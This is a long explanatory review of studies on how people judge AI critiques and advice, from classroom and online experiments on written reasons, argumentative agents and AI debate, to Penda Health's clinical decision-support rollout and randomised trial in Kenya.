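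The formula for flawed plans also predicts a drop among the best readers if people search less after an AI has checked their work. For an expert who would catch 60% of flaws alone, instead of the 30% in the earlier example, the break-even uptake rises from about 46% to about 84%. It is still about 76% if this expert catches twice as many flaws after a clean verdict and spoils half as many sound plans after a false alarm. A check that helps a beginner can therefore make an expert worse, unless the expert keeps searching as thoroughly.

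Professional checkers don't necessarily improve when they add AI, either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared teams that assessed whether published social science results could be reproduced. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without AI. By contrast, serious flaws dropped sharply among Anthropic's analysts, who had a newer model and were producing an analysis rather than looking for problems in somebody else's work.

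Experts also tended to follow suggestions long before language models existed. In another study that The Transmitter describes, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price influenced them as much as it did students. The students mostly admitted this, while the agents insisted they had relied on the property and their own judgement. Anthropic's analysts similarly gave technical reasons without saying where those reasons came from. A professional's explanation of a decision is therefore poor evidence that an adviser didn't influence it.

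It also matters whether professionals treat an AI's error differently from a colleague's, which *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. The researchers separately varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. In an advisory check, a lenient error corresponds to passing a flawed plan and a harsh one to a false alarm, so an overseer who corrects one kind well may still correct the other poorly. One of the researchers told Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

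There is less evidence on training. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the AI course, so the trial doesn't show how untrained physicians would have done. The course may have prevented some mistakes, but it clearly didn't make the physicians safe from wrong advice. An organisation that relies on a similar course as its main safeguard should expect many errors to get through.

Everyone in these trials also had the final say, which let them reject bad advice but didn't help them recognise it. To do that, they needed a way to test the advice without relying on the AI. Njeri could check the alert about the baby's heart by listening to the heartbeat. The analysts had no equivalent test because their data supported either option, so they would have had to decide for themselves what the cooperative should care about. A test also helps only if people use it, and many investors in the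 fund experiment apparently never worked out the fees.

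## Experiments comparing ways of delivering the critique

Some researchers have tried to help people recognise bad advice by changing how the AI delivers it. They vary when the AI gives its advice, what it criticises, whether it argues for one side, and who decides if the AI and the person disagree.

Changing how a critique is delivered can make people warier of everything the AI says, or better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose someone accepts 80% of an AI's correct suggestions and 60% of its wrong ones. If she becomes warier and accepts 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the gap is still 20 points, so she is no better at telling them apart. Whether her decisions improve depends on how often the AI is right. If the gap widens because she accepts fewer wrong suggestions and just as many correct ones, her decisions should improve however often the AI is right.

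### Making people think before they accept

Asking people for a reason is a simple way to slow them down. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this on 129 students in a university data science course. Each student had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. One cited a made-up theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Half the students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

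Students who had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion accepted 41% of the flawed ones, compared with 65% for the other students. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions was therefore 45 points with reasons and 16 without. Because rejections also required a reason, students weren't rejecting suggestions just to avoid extra writing. Both groups had seen a note that AI content can include mistakes, but the note alone wasn't enough to stop students from accepting most of the flawed suggestions.

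The main drawback was the extra time. Among students who didn't accept all eight suggestions, the median time rose from two minutes to five. This was worthwhile when half of the suggestions were flawed, because students wrote about eight reasons for each flawed suggestion they avoided. If only one suggestion in 20 were flawed, they would have to write about 80 reasons for each.

Students often gave shallow reasons. They defended flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same few words. Tao and colleagues can show that the requirement worked, but they can't show how it worked.

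Asking reviewers to think in a particular way gave less clear results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. GPT-4o had produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the plans contained a planted error. One group reviewed the output without any guiding questions. A second group had to work out what the AI had assumed when it chose a particular step. A third had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth answered both kinds of question.

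In the raw results, people who considered assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether the output contained an error, but their advantage was significant only over the what-if group, not over the group without prompts. People who answered both kinds of question did no better than those who only considered assumptions. The prompts did not measurably change the overall mental load of the tasks.

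A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranked the four groups in exactly the opposite order. It put the assumptions group's odds of a correct judgement at less than half those of the group without prompts. It also made the tasks with planted errors look easier, although raw accuracy was lower on them. Counting mistakes as correct answers would explain both reversals, but Ghosh and colleagues don't raise this possibility and describe the two rankings as consistent. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for either prompt. It also tested people reviewing an AI's plan rather than their own.

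An AI can also vary how much it says depending on the person and the case. Harvard's engineering school describes a system by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that can show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold its answer, based on the person's skill, how much they enjoy analytical thinking, and the AI's confidence. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback which actions work best.

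In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those using the version trained for accuracy made better choices than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the system also produced synergy. But it requires a measure of each person's skill and data from many decisions with known answers, which a café owner opening a second branch for the only time in her life can't provide.

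### Criticising the person's own reasoning

Most AI advice concerns the AI's own answer, which leaves people to work out where their reasoning went wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) tested AI-Assisted Critical Thinking, a system that examines the person's argument instead. Participants saw eight facts about a house, predicted whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price, ticked the facts that supported their prediction and rated their confidence.

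Suppose someone predicts a high price because the house has a large living area and four bedrooms. A statistical model trained on past sales estimates how likely a high price is given only those two facts, averaging over the possible values of the other six. Say the answer is 60%. The system then runs three tests:

1. **Gaps.** The model adds each fact the person left out, one at a time. If adding the house's age lowers the estimate to 45%, she has overlooked a fact that counts against her prediction. The system raises any change of more than four percentage points, including a rise, which means that she has missed supporting evidence.
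2. **Unreliability.** The model removes each fact she used, one at a time. If the estimate rises to 66% without the number of bedrooms, that fact was weakening her case, perhaps because four bedrooms in the same space means smaller rooms.
3. **Conflict.** The model looks for the facts that make the strongest case for a different price. If the house's age and kitchen quality make a medium price 70% likely, the system raises it as an alternative. The threshold is one in three, the chance of guessing correctly among three price categories.

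For each problem, the system first prompts the user to say how the change would affect her own confidence. It then shows her the model's estimate and the pattern among matching houses in the sales data. She can revise her prediction after each test, but she never sees the model's own prediction.

The experiment had 402 participants in four groups, and the model was right about 80% of the houses. One group worked alone, one saw the model's prediction with an explanation, one saw evidence for and against every price category, and one used the critical-thinking system. When the model was wrong, 54% of final answers in the critical-thinking group matched its prediction (over-reliance), compared with 67% in the group that saw the prediction. But when the model was right, 28% of the critical-thinking group's answers differed from its prediction (under-reliance), compared with 20% in the group that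 saw the prediction.

With a model this accurate, that was a bad trade-off. Per 100 houses, the critical-thinking group matched about 2.5 fewer wrong predictions but failed to match about 6 more correct ones. At these rates, the system would lead to more accurate choices than showing the prediction only if the model were right less than about 62% of the time. Even that figure assumes that everyone who avoided a wrong prediction chose the right price. In the experiment, the system's users were not significantly more accurate than people working alone, whereas both simpler kinds of help raised accuracy.

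Some of the drop in over-reliance may be an artefact, because the critical-thinking group never saw the model's prediction, so any match with it may have been a coincidence. But the group that saw evidence for every category didn't see the prediction either. When people in that group had started with a different answer from the model's, they switched to its answer 39% of the time, almost as often as those who saw the prediction (41%). The critical-thinking group switched only 24% of the time, so the questioning seems to have made people hold on to their own answers.

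Users who were questioned also reported higher mental demand (3.9 out of 5) than people who saw the prediction (3.3). Of the 102 questioned users who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would rather just have the prediction. Some complained of too much information or said the system made them doubt themselves. Over-reliance fell only among people who had a degree, knew something about the housing market or were very familiar with AI. Tian and colleagues suggest that such people may cope better with detailed feedback, but they compared many subgroups, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

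The system can only test reasons that users select by ticking boxes. If someone predicts a low price because the house is beside a motorway, there is no box for that reason. A language model can read reasons written in the user's own words. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ExtendAI, which relies on this ability. The user writes out what she plans to buy or sell and why, and the model returns her text with its comments inserted in bold.

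Twenty-one people chose from 31 funds to build a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old investor. They worked on a simulated trading platform and used both ExtendAI and a second assistant that simply recommended funds. ExtendAI led to slightly better portfolios and fitted better into people's own thinking, but it took more effort and offered fewer new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred.

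ExtendAI resembles an ordinary advisory check, since the person writes a plan and an AI comments on it. But 21 people are too few to establish a small difference in results, and comparing two assistants can't show whether either is better than none. ExtendAI's weakness in offering new ideas also matters for plan review, because a model that comments line by line on a plan for a second café may improve every line without mentioning that the owner could extend her opening hours instead. Tian and colleagues add that feedback from a general language model tends to be broad, whereas their own system can show how much a particular fact matters. ExtendAI can therefore consider more kinds of reasons, but it gives the user less basis for checking its comments.

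### Arguing against the plan

Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Han and Martelaro (2026) recount in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* that people do this badly when they don't believe what they are arguing, and that colleagues may come to dislike them for it. If an AI argues instead, no colleague risks being disliked. In an earlier experiment, Chiang and colleagues gave groups an AI devil's advocate for predicting risks, and it improved their decisions under some conditions. But an adviser that always objects will object to every sound plan too, so users can't infer from an objection that a plan is flawed and have to judge each argument on its merits.

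Han and Martelaro tested an arguing agent on a design task, which had no single right answer. They asked 45 design students to improve a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After all the students had drafted their ideas, one group reviewed them without help. A second group followed written instructions for thinking through conflicts between the people affected. A third received objections from an agent based on GPT-4.1. The agent spoke for people such as city staff or older residents, in a deliberately hostile tone. It raised four objections, the students responded, and it raised four more.

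Students who worked with the agent edited an average of 1.9 ideas, compared with 1.6 for those with written instructions and 0.5 for those without help. Some changes were substantial. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve all questions online. After the agent's objection that older people might not use computers or smartphones, the student changed the plan so that the chatbot would record the details and pass the conversation to a call centre.

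The difference in edits between students who used the agent and students who got written instructions was not statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking who would object, which a person can do without an AI. But the written instructions seemed to inhibit students, who added an average of only 0.8 new ideas, compared with 2.1 in the group without help. Students who used the agent added 1.3, and several of those ideas answered a specific objection.

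The experiment shows that students changed their plans, but not that the plans got better, because nobody independently scored the designs. Some students said they felt more confident because their ideas had been tested against the agent. That confidence may be misplaced, because the agent invented its objections and no actual resident had seen the designs. Students could also mark ideas they didn't want challenged, and 11 of the 15 did. Several used this to protect their decision to use a chatbot or AI. If people can choose what gets criticised, they may protect the assumptions that most need checking.

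Another approach is to have two AIs argue opposite sides and let a person judge. Researchers developed this kind of debate so that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people took part in experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical developments. Judges chose between a true and a false claim, read arguments and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one claim over three short turns. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one claim, which was as likely to be false as true.

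Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing one advocate left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Part of the gain from debate may only reflect the low starting point. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the broader topic, but the debate group's accuracy happened to start below 50%. If the arguments had just confused those judges into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had about 90 judges and the other had about 80, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance.

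The result still fits the experiment on investment funds, in which a single persuasive chatbot helped people when it was right and misled them when it was wrong. With two advocates, the reader at least sees the best case against the false claim. But the reader has to read both sides, and a plan with many parts would need many debates.

AI judges benefited less reliably than human judges, though the paper's title overstates the difference. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models had less to gain than the human judges because they already knew most of the answers. But the results were still mixed when the researchers lowered the AI judges' starting accuracy to about 50% by instructing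 half of them to hold false beliefs. An organisation that uses AI debates to check its plans therefore shouldn't assume that a cheaper model can replace the human judge.

### Giving reasons for a verdict

A critique normally comes with reasons, which should help people spot a bad critique. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage*. They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social ventures, on the first round of a health competition. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 real proposals should go forward, with a timer set to two and a half minutes per proposal. Every screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare pass-or-fail verdict from GPT-4 on each criterion, or the same verdict with reasons.

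Screeners agreed with 38% of GPT-4's rejections when they worked without AI, about 60% when they saw its verdict, and 65% when they also saw its reasons. Reasons made no difference when GPT-4 had rejected a proposal on factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. But when it had rejected one on a matter of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Expert screeners were no less likely than the others to follow GPT-4.

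The reasons therefore persuaded people most where they were hardest to check. A screener can check the application to see whether there is a prototype, but has to judge whether the proposal deserves attention. A language model can also write a plausible justification for almost any conclusion, so GPT-4's reasons weren't a record of how it had reached its verdict.

Following the AI more often would be good if its verdicts were better than the screeners'. In a later version of the research, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane and colleagues report that both kinds of AI help led to better screening than no AI. Adding reasons to the AI's verdicts made screeners follow them more often but did not improve the quality of screening. There was also some evidence that reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with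 high potential. These screeners were judging strangers' proposals, and people reviewing their own plans might resist a well-written rejection more strongly.

### Letting a second person settle disagreements

In all of these designs, the person judges the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that removes this step by having a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without seeing the AI's answer, and breaks the tie.

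Researchers applied the tie-breaker method to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. It was more accurate than AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

The method did better because people seldom change their minds. People who started with the wrong answer and then received correct advice from the AI adopted it only 34% of the time. A tie-breaker, who had no earlier answer to defend, agreed with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the person was wrong. But when the AI was wrong and the person was right, the tie-breaker supported the person only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time.

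The table applies these rates to 1,000 yes-or-no cases, assuming that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| First judgements | Cases | Correct in the end with AI advice | Correct in the end with a tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 140 | 112 | 66 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 240 | 82 | 170 |
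| Both wrong | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 754 | 796 |

The tie-breaker loses 46 cases in the second row but gains 88 in the third, because the AI is right more often than the person. The AI was right 77% of the time in the datasets. The method was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held, advice would be more accurate only if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

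The method also depends on a competent tie-breaker. In one dataset, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, compared with 87% for the AI, and some forms of AI advice with an explanation worked better than using a tie-breaker. But for the least accurate third of people, accuracy was 17 points higher when one of the most accurate third broke the tie than when they received AI advice. A hospital could therefore ask senior doctors to review only the cases on which a junior doctor and the AI disagree.

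These figures come from recombining old judgements, not from a new trial. No one in the data served as a tie-breaker, and a doctor who knows that a case is disputed may judge it differently. The method also used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advice method used only one, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements independent.

The method also takes the final decision away from the first person whenever she disagrees with the AI, so it is no longer an advisory check. That may suit a hospital reading scans, but not a patient choosing a treatment or an owner risking her savings. It also works only for questions with a short list of possible answers. A person and an AI can agree that a mole is malignant, but two assessments of a business plan may reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons. The café owner could still write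 down her decision before seeing the AI's, and ask a colleague if the two decisions differ. But if she keeps the final say, she may stick with a wrong answer, as people did in the datasets.

### Which changes helped and where the results conflict

Three of these studies report how often people's final answers matched the AI's when it was right and when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues' figures cover only cases where the first person and the AI disagreed, so the figures can be compared fairly within each study but not between studies.

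| Study | Design | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Accept or reject each suggestion | 81% | 65% | 16 |
| Tao and colleagues | Same, with written reasons | 86% | 41% | 45 |
| Tian and colleagues | AI's prediction shown | 80% | 67% | 13 |
| Tian and colleagues | Critique of the person's argument | 72% | 54% | 18 |
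| Berger and colleagues | AI advice | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| Berger and colleagues | Independent tie-breaker | 71% | 53% | 18 |

Of the three designs, only written reasons clearly made people better at telling good advice from bad. The other two mainly changed how often the final answer matched the AI's. The tie-breaker sided with the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right about four times in five in both studies. For the same reason, the critical-thinking system gained nothing by making people warier. With a much less accurate AI, the results could have been reversed. An organisation therefore needs some idea of how accurately its AI judges the organisation's plans before choosing a design that encourages trust or doubt.

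The evidence on forced reflection is inconsistent. Writing a reason for each decision helped, but answering questions about assumptions may have helped or harmed, depending on which analysis is correct. This may be because the students who wrote reasons were judging a specific change to a text they had just written, whereas the people who answered questions had to find an error somewhere in a long document they hadn't written. If so, a critique should make separate, specific points that the person accepts or rejects one by one. But the finding on written reasons comes from one class, and nobody has repeated it with professionals.

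Results on explanations conflict too. In the pooled results from hundreds of experiments, people gained more from AI that explained its answer, but explanations only made the competition screeners more likely to follow the AI. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explanations than with advice alone. Explanations probably help more when they point to something the reader can check.

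Opposition helped more reliably when people heard both sides. The measured benefits were more edits in one experiment and more correct answers to factual questions in another, so neither experiment shows that an opponent makes a plan more likely to succeed. In the debate experiments, taking a vote among several human judges raised accuracy further, from 43% to 62.5%. Letting judges discuss the question after a debate did not help, which supports collecting their opinions separately.

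People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Most users of the critical-thinking system wanted the direct predictions that made people over-rely on the model. Participants in the experiment on prompts found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that received them had the worst raw results. All of these participants had to complete the steps the researchers set, whereas people outside an experiment can abandon a check they find tiring.

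## Field trials of AI review in clinics, peer review and software

Field trials test AI review while people do their ordinary jobs. AI Consult, the tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, is unusually well documented because Penda tried it in two forms and researchers twice compared clinicians with and without it.

### The version that waited for clinicians to ask

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button in the patient's record and chose the kind of advice they wanted, such as a full consultation or a short summary. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians asked for advice in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months. Use rose from 4% to 47% during that time. Clinicians chose the summary for 61% of requests and the full consultation for 15%.

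Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case seemed familiar and use it for complex or unclear ones. Using it selectively saves time, but people can't ask for help with mistakes they don't suspect. Njeri thought the baby with the heart defect had a cold, so she would have had little reason to consult the tool. Obong'o and colleagues conclude that when clinicians are overconfident, they won't use tools that run only on request.

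Clinicians who did ask often left risky plans unchanged. In the safety review of 1,469 consultations, Agweyu and colleagues found 420 in which the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan. The model had given helpful guidance in 362 of these. They calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice.

When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases of harmful advice, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can follow such advice by doing nothing, whereas following a correct warning means changing the plan. This may explain why clinicians seemed to prefer bad advice.

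### Delivering warnings in time

The second version, introduced in January 2025, gives the green, yellow or red verdicts described earlier. It runs automatically, so clinicians no longer have to ask, but the warnings must arrive before they act and be few enough that they keep reading them.

At first, when dozens of clinicians used the tool at once, it responded slowly and its advice came too late. Korom and colleagues report that engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also preferred a fast model to slower reasoning models, which might have given better advice on difficult cases. Some clinicians wrote their notes only after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when even fast advice would come too late, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

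Badly chosen triggers produced pointless warnings. According to OpenAI, an early version flagged missing blood pressure readings that Penda doesn't routinely take for children. The designers caught another fault in testing. Acknowledging one red alert made the software check whatever the clinician was typing, and the unfinished notes set off another.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. For those without it, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. The difference probably comes from two swapped digits, since the paper gives 20,589 visits for the AI group and OpenAI's summary gives 20,859.

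A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits on a five-point scale. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
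|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

The tool reduced all four kinds of error, but about half of the treatments still contained one.

Much of the benefit seems to have depended on how Penda managed its staff. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the final verdict in at least one category was still red. At the start, this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the AI's alerts and for those who could not. In March, Penda began to coach clinicians individually, publicly recognise those who used the tool well, and send each clinician their own rate and ranking. The share then fell to 20% in the group that saw the alerts and stayed near 40% in the other.

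The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. The improvement can't all be credited to coaching, because Penda was also making the software faster and improving the instructions to the model. The uncertainty ranges for the two periods also overlap. Not every clinician responded. The share left in red fell from as much as 20% to zero among the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates, but it rose again towards the end among the tenth with the highest rates.

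Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first verdict in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may instead have learned to write notes that avoid red verdicts.

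The same doubt applies to the resolved alerts, because clinicians could clear some of them by adding a sentence to the notes. The physicians' ratings suggest that the changes were more than cosmetic, but the physicians also saw only the notes. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a model might rate notes more highly if a similar model had helped to improve them.

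The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Since the tool prevented one treatment error every 14 visits, clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes per treatment error avoided, though using the tool during that time also prevented other errors. That is a considerable amount of time for a clinician who sees five or six patients an hour.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the rollout, seven in the AI group and five in the other, and each group had one death. In the AI group, the infant whose red alerts the clinician may never have seen died. In the other group, a young adult died after coming in with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The tool, running silently, had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. Reviewers judged that correct use of the tool could have prevented both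 deaths. The model raised the right concern in both cases, but two deaths are too few to show whether the tool saves lives.

Patients reported no clear benefit from the AI. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care outside Penda was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted.

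OpenAI paid for the study, helped to write the paper and selected the physicians who rated the notes, so a trial with other funding was a useful next step.

### The randomised trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended, and ran until 16 July. The Gates Foundation funded it, although OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They added no new incentives to use the tool, so the trial measured the effect of the tool more than that of the campaign to encourage its use.

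Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They counted a treatment failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the AI, but the interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with no effect.

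The raw percentages give an odds ratio for failure of about 1.08, slightly worse with AI, but the adjusted figure suggests that the AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes the raw percentages, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

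The likely reason is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The trial enrolled 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group at the Zimmerman clinic, but 90 and 585 at the Pipeline clinic. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse. The following example uses invented numbers.

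| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 3,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics together | 100 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

The AI cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients were at the clinic that treats sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

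The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, and it was the trial's main analysis. But it relies on a statistical model to separate the effect of the AI from differences among 16 clinics and 103 clinicians, using fewer than 200 failures. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method makes such agreement more likely because it pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Although that difference is tiny compared with 4,700 patients, it is substantial relative to 100 failures.

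The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. With so few cases, the trial could not rule out a rare harm.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%, a total of about 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A flow chart in the paper breaks down these responses by the quality of the advice.

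| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected unsafe advice more often than sound advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as sound advice, and they followed at least part of the unsafe advice in 25 of 42 cases (60%). The rate for harmful advice from the first version was almost the same (58%). The redesign may therefore have increased the uptake of good advice without making clinicians better at resisting bad advice. Harmful advice was rarer among the red alerts than in the first version, but the comparison is loose because the first version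 commented on all kinds of cases and red alerts cover only the most serious.

The panel judged the clinicians' responses to 716 of the 1,000 alerts (71.6%) to be unjustified. The flow chart shows that clinicians had partly followed the advice in 487 of these cases, rejected it in 214 and fully followed it in 15. The 71.6% is therefore not the share of rejections that were unjustified.

The panel considered only 18 of the 232 outright rejections justified. By the panel's standard, clinicians usually decided badly when they rejected the advice, but that standard was demanding. The panel accepted only 86 of the 573 partial responses, although a clinician might sensibly follow the main point of an alert and leave out a test that the patient can't afford. The panel had also just rated the advice, and reviewers who think advice is sound will tend to see any departure from it as a mistake.

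Whether uptake exceeded the theoretical example's break-even level of about 46% depends on how uptake is defined. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the sound alerts, well below that level, and at least partly followed 78%, well above it.

### Why better plans did not lead to clearly better outcomes

The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits and scored the clinicians with AI higher in every respect. Their odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times those of clinicians without AI, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Several explanations could reconcile these higher ratings with the lack of a clear effect on treatment failures, and more than one may be true.

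Treatment failures were too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit. The control group's failure rate was 2%, as Agweyu and colleagues had planned, although they partly blame a lower rate than they expected. The main problem was that they designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 20 per 1,000 patients to 10. In the rollout, treatment errors fell by only 13%. If failures fell in the same proportion, the tool would prevent between two and three per 1,000 patients, and a trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that reliably. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told NPR that about 139,000 would be needed.

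Many patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that much of primary care deals with common conditions, some of which clear up by themselves. A better treatment plan for a cold, for example, makes little difference to the patient's recovery. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment, for whom a missed warning could matter most, and it tracked outcomes for only 14 days, which is too short to show the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

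The effect may also have been weaker because clinicians mostly accepted the easy parts of the advice, such as recording more details, and left the prescription unchanged. The plan would then improve more than the treatment. The control group may also have benefited from the tool indirectly. Its clinicians worked in the same clinics as those who had the tool and could discuss cases with them, and some may have used the tool themselves during the rollout and kept the habits they learned.

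The notes may have improved more than the care. The software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, and the panel judged the record. A clinician who pastes in "advise patient to return if fever persists" gets a better note even if she never tells the patient.

The trial's more concrete measures of care partly support this explanation. Among patients with a fever, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group. The trial also found no clear differences in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, in diagnosing or treating high blood pressure, or in handling malnutrition in children. But most of these comparisons involved few patients (only 59 people received malaria drugs, for example), so the trial could have missed large improvements.

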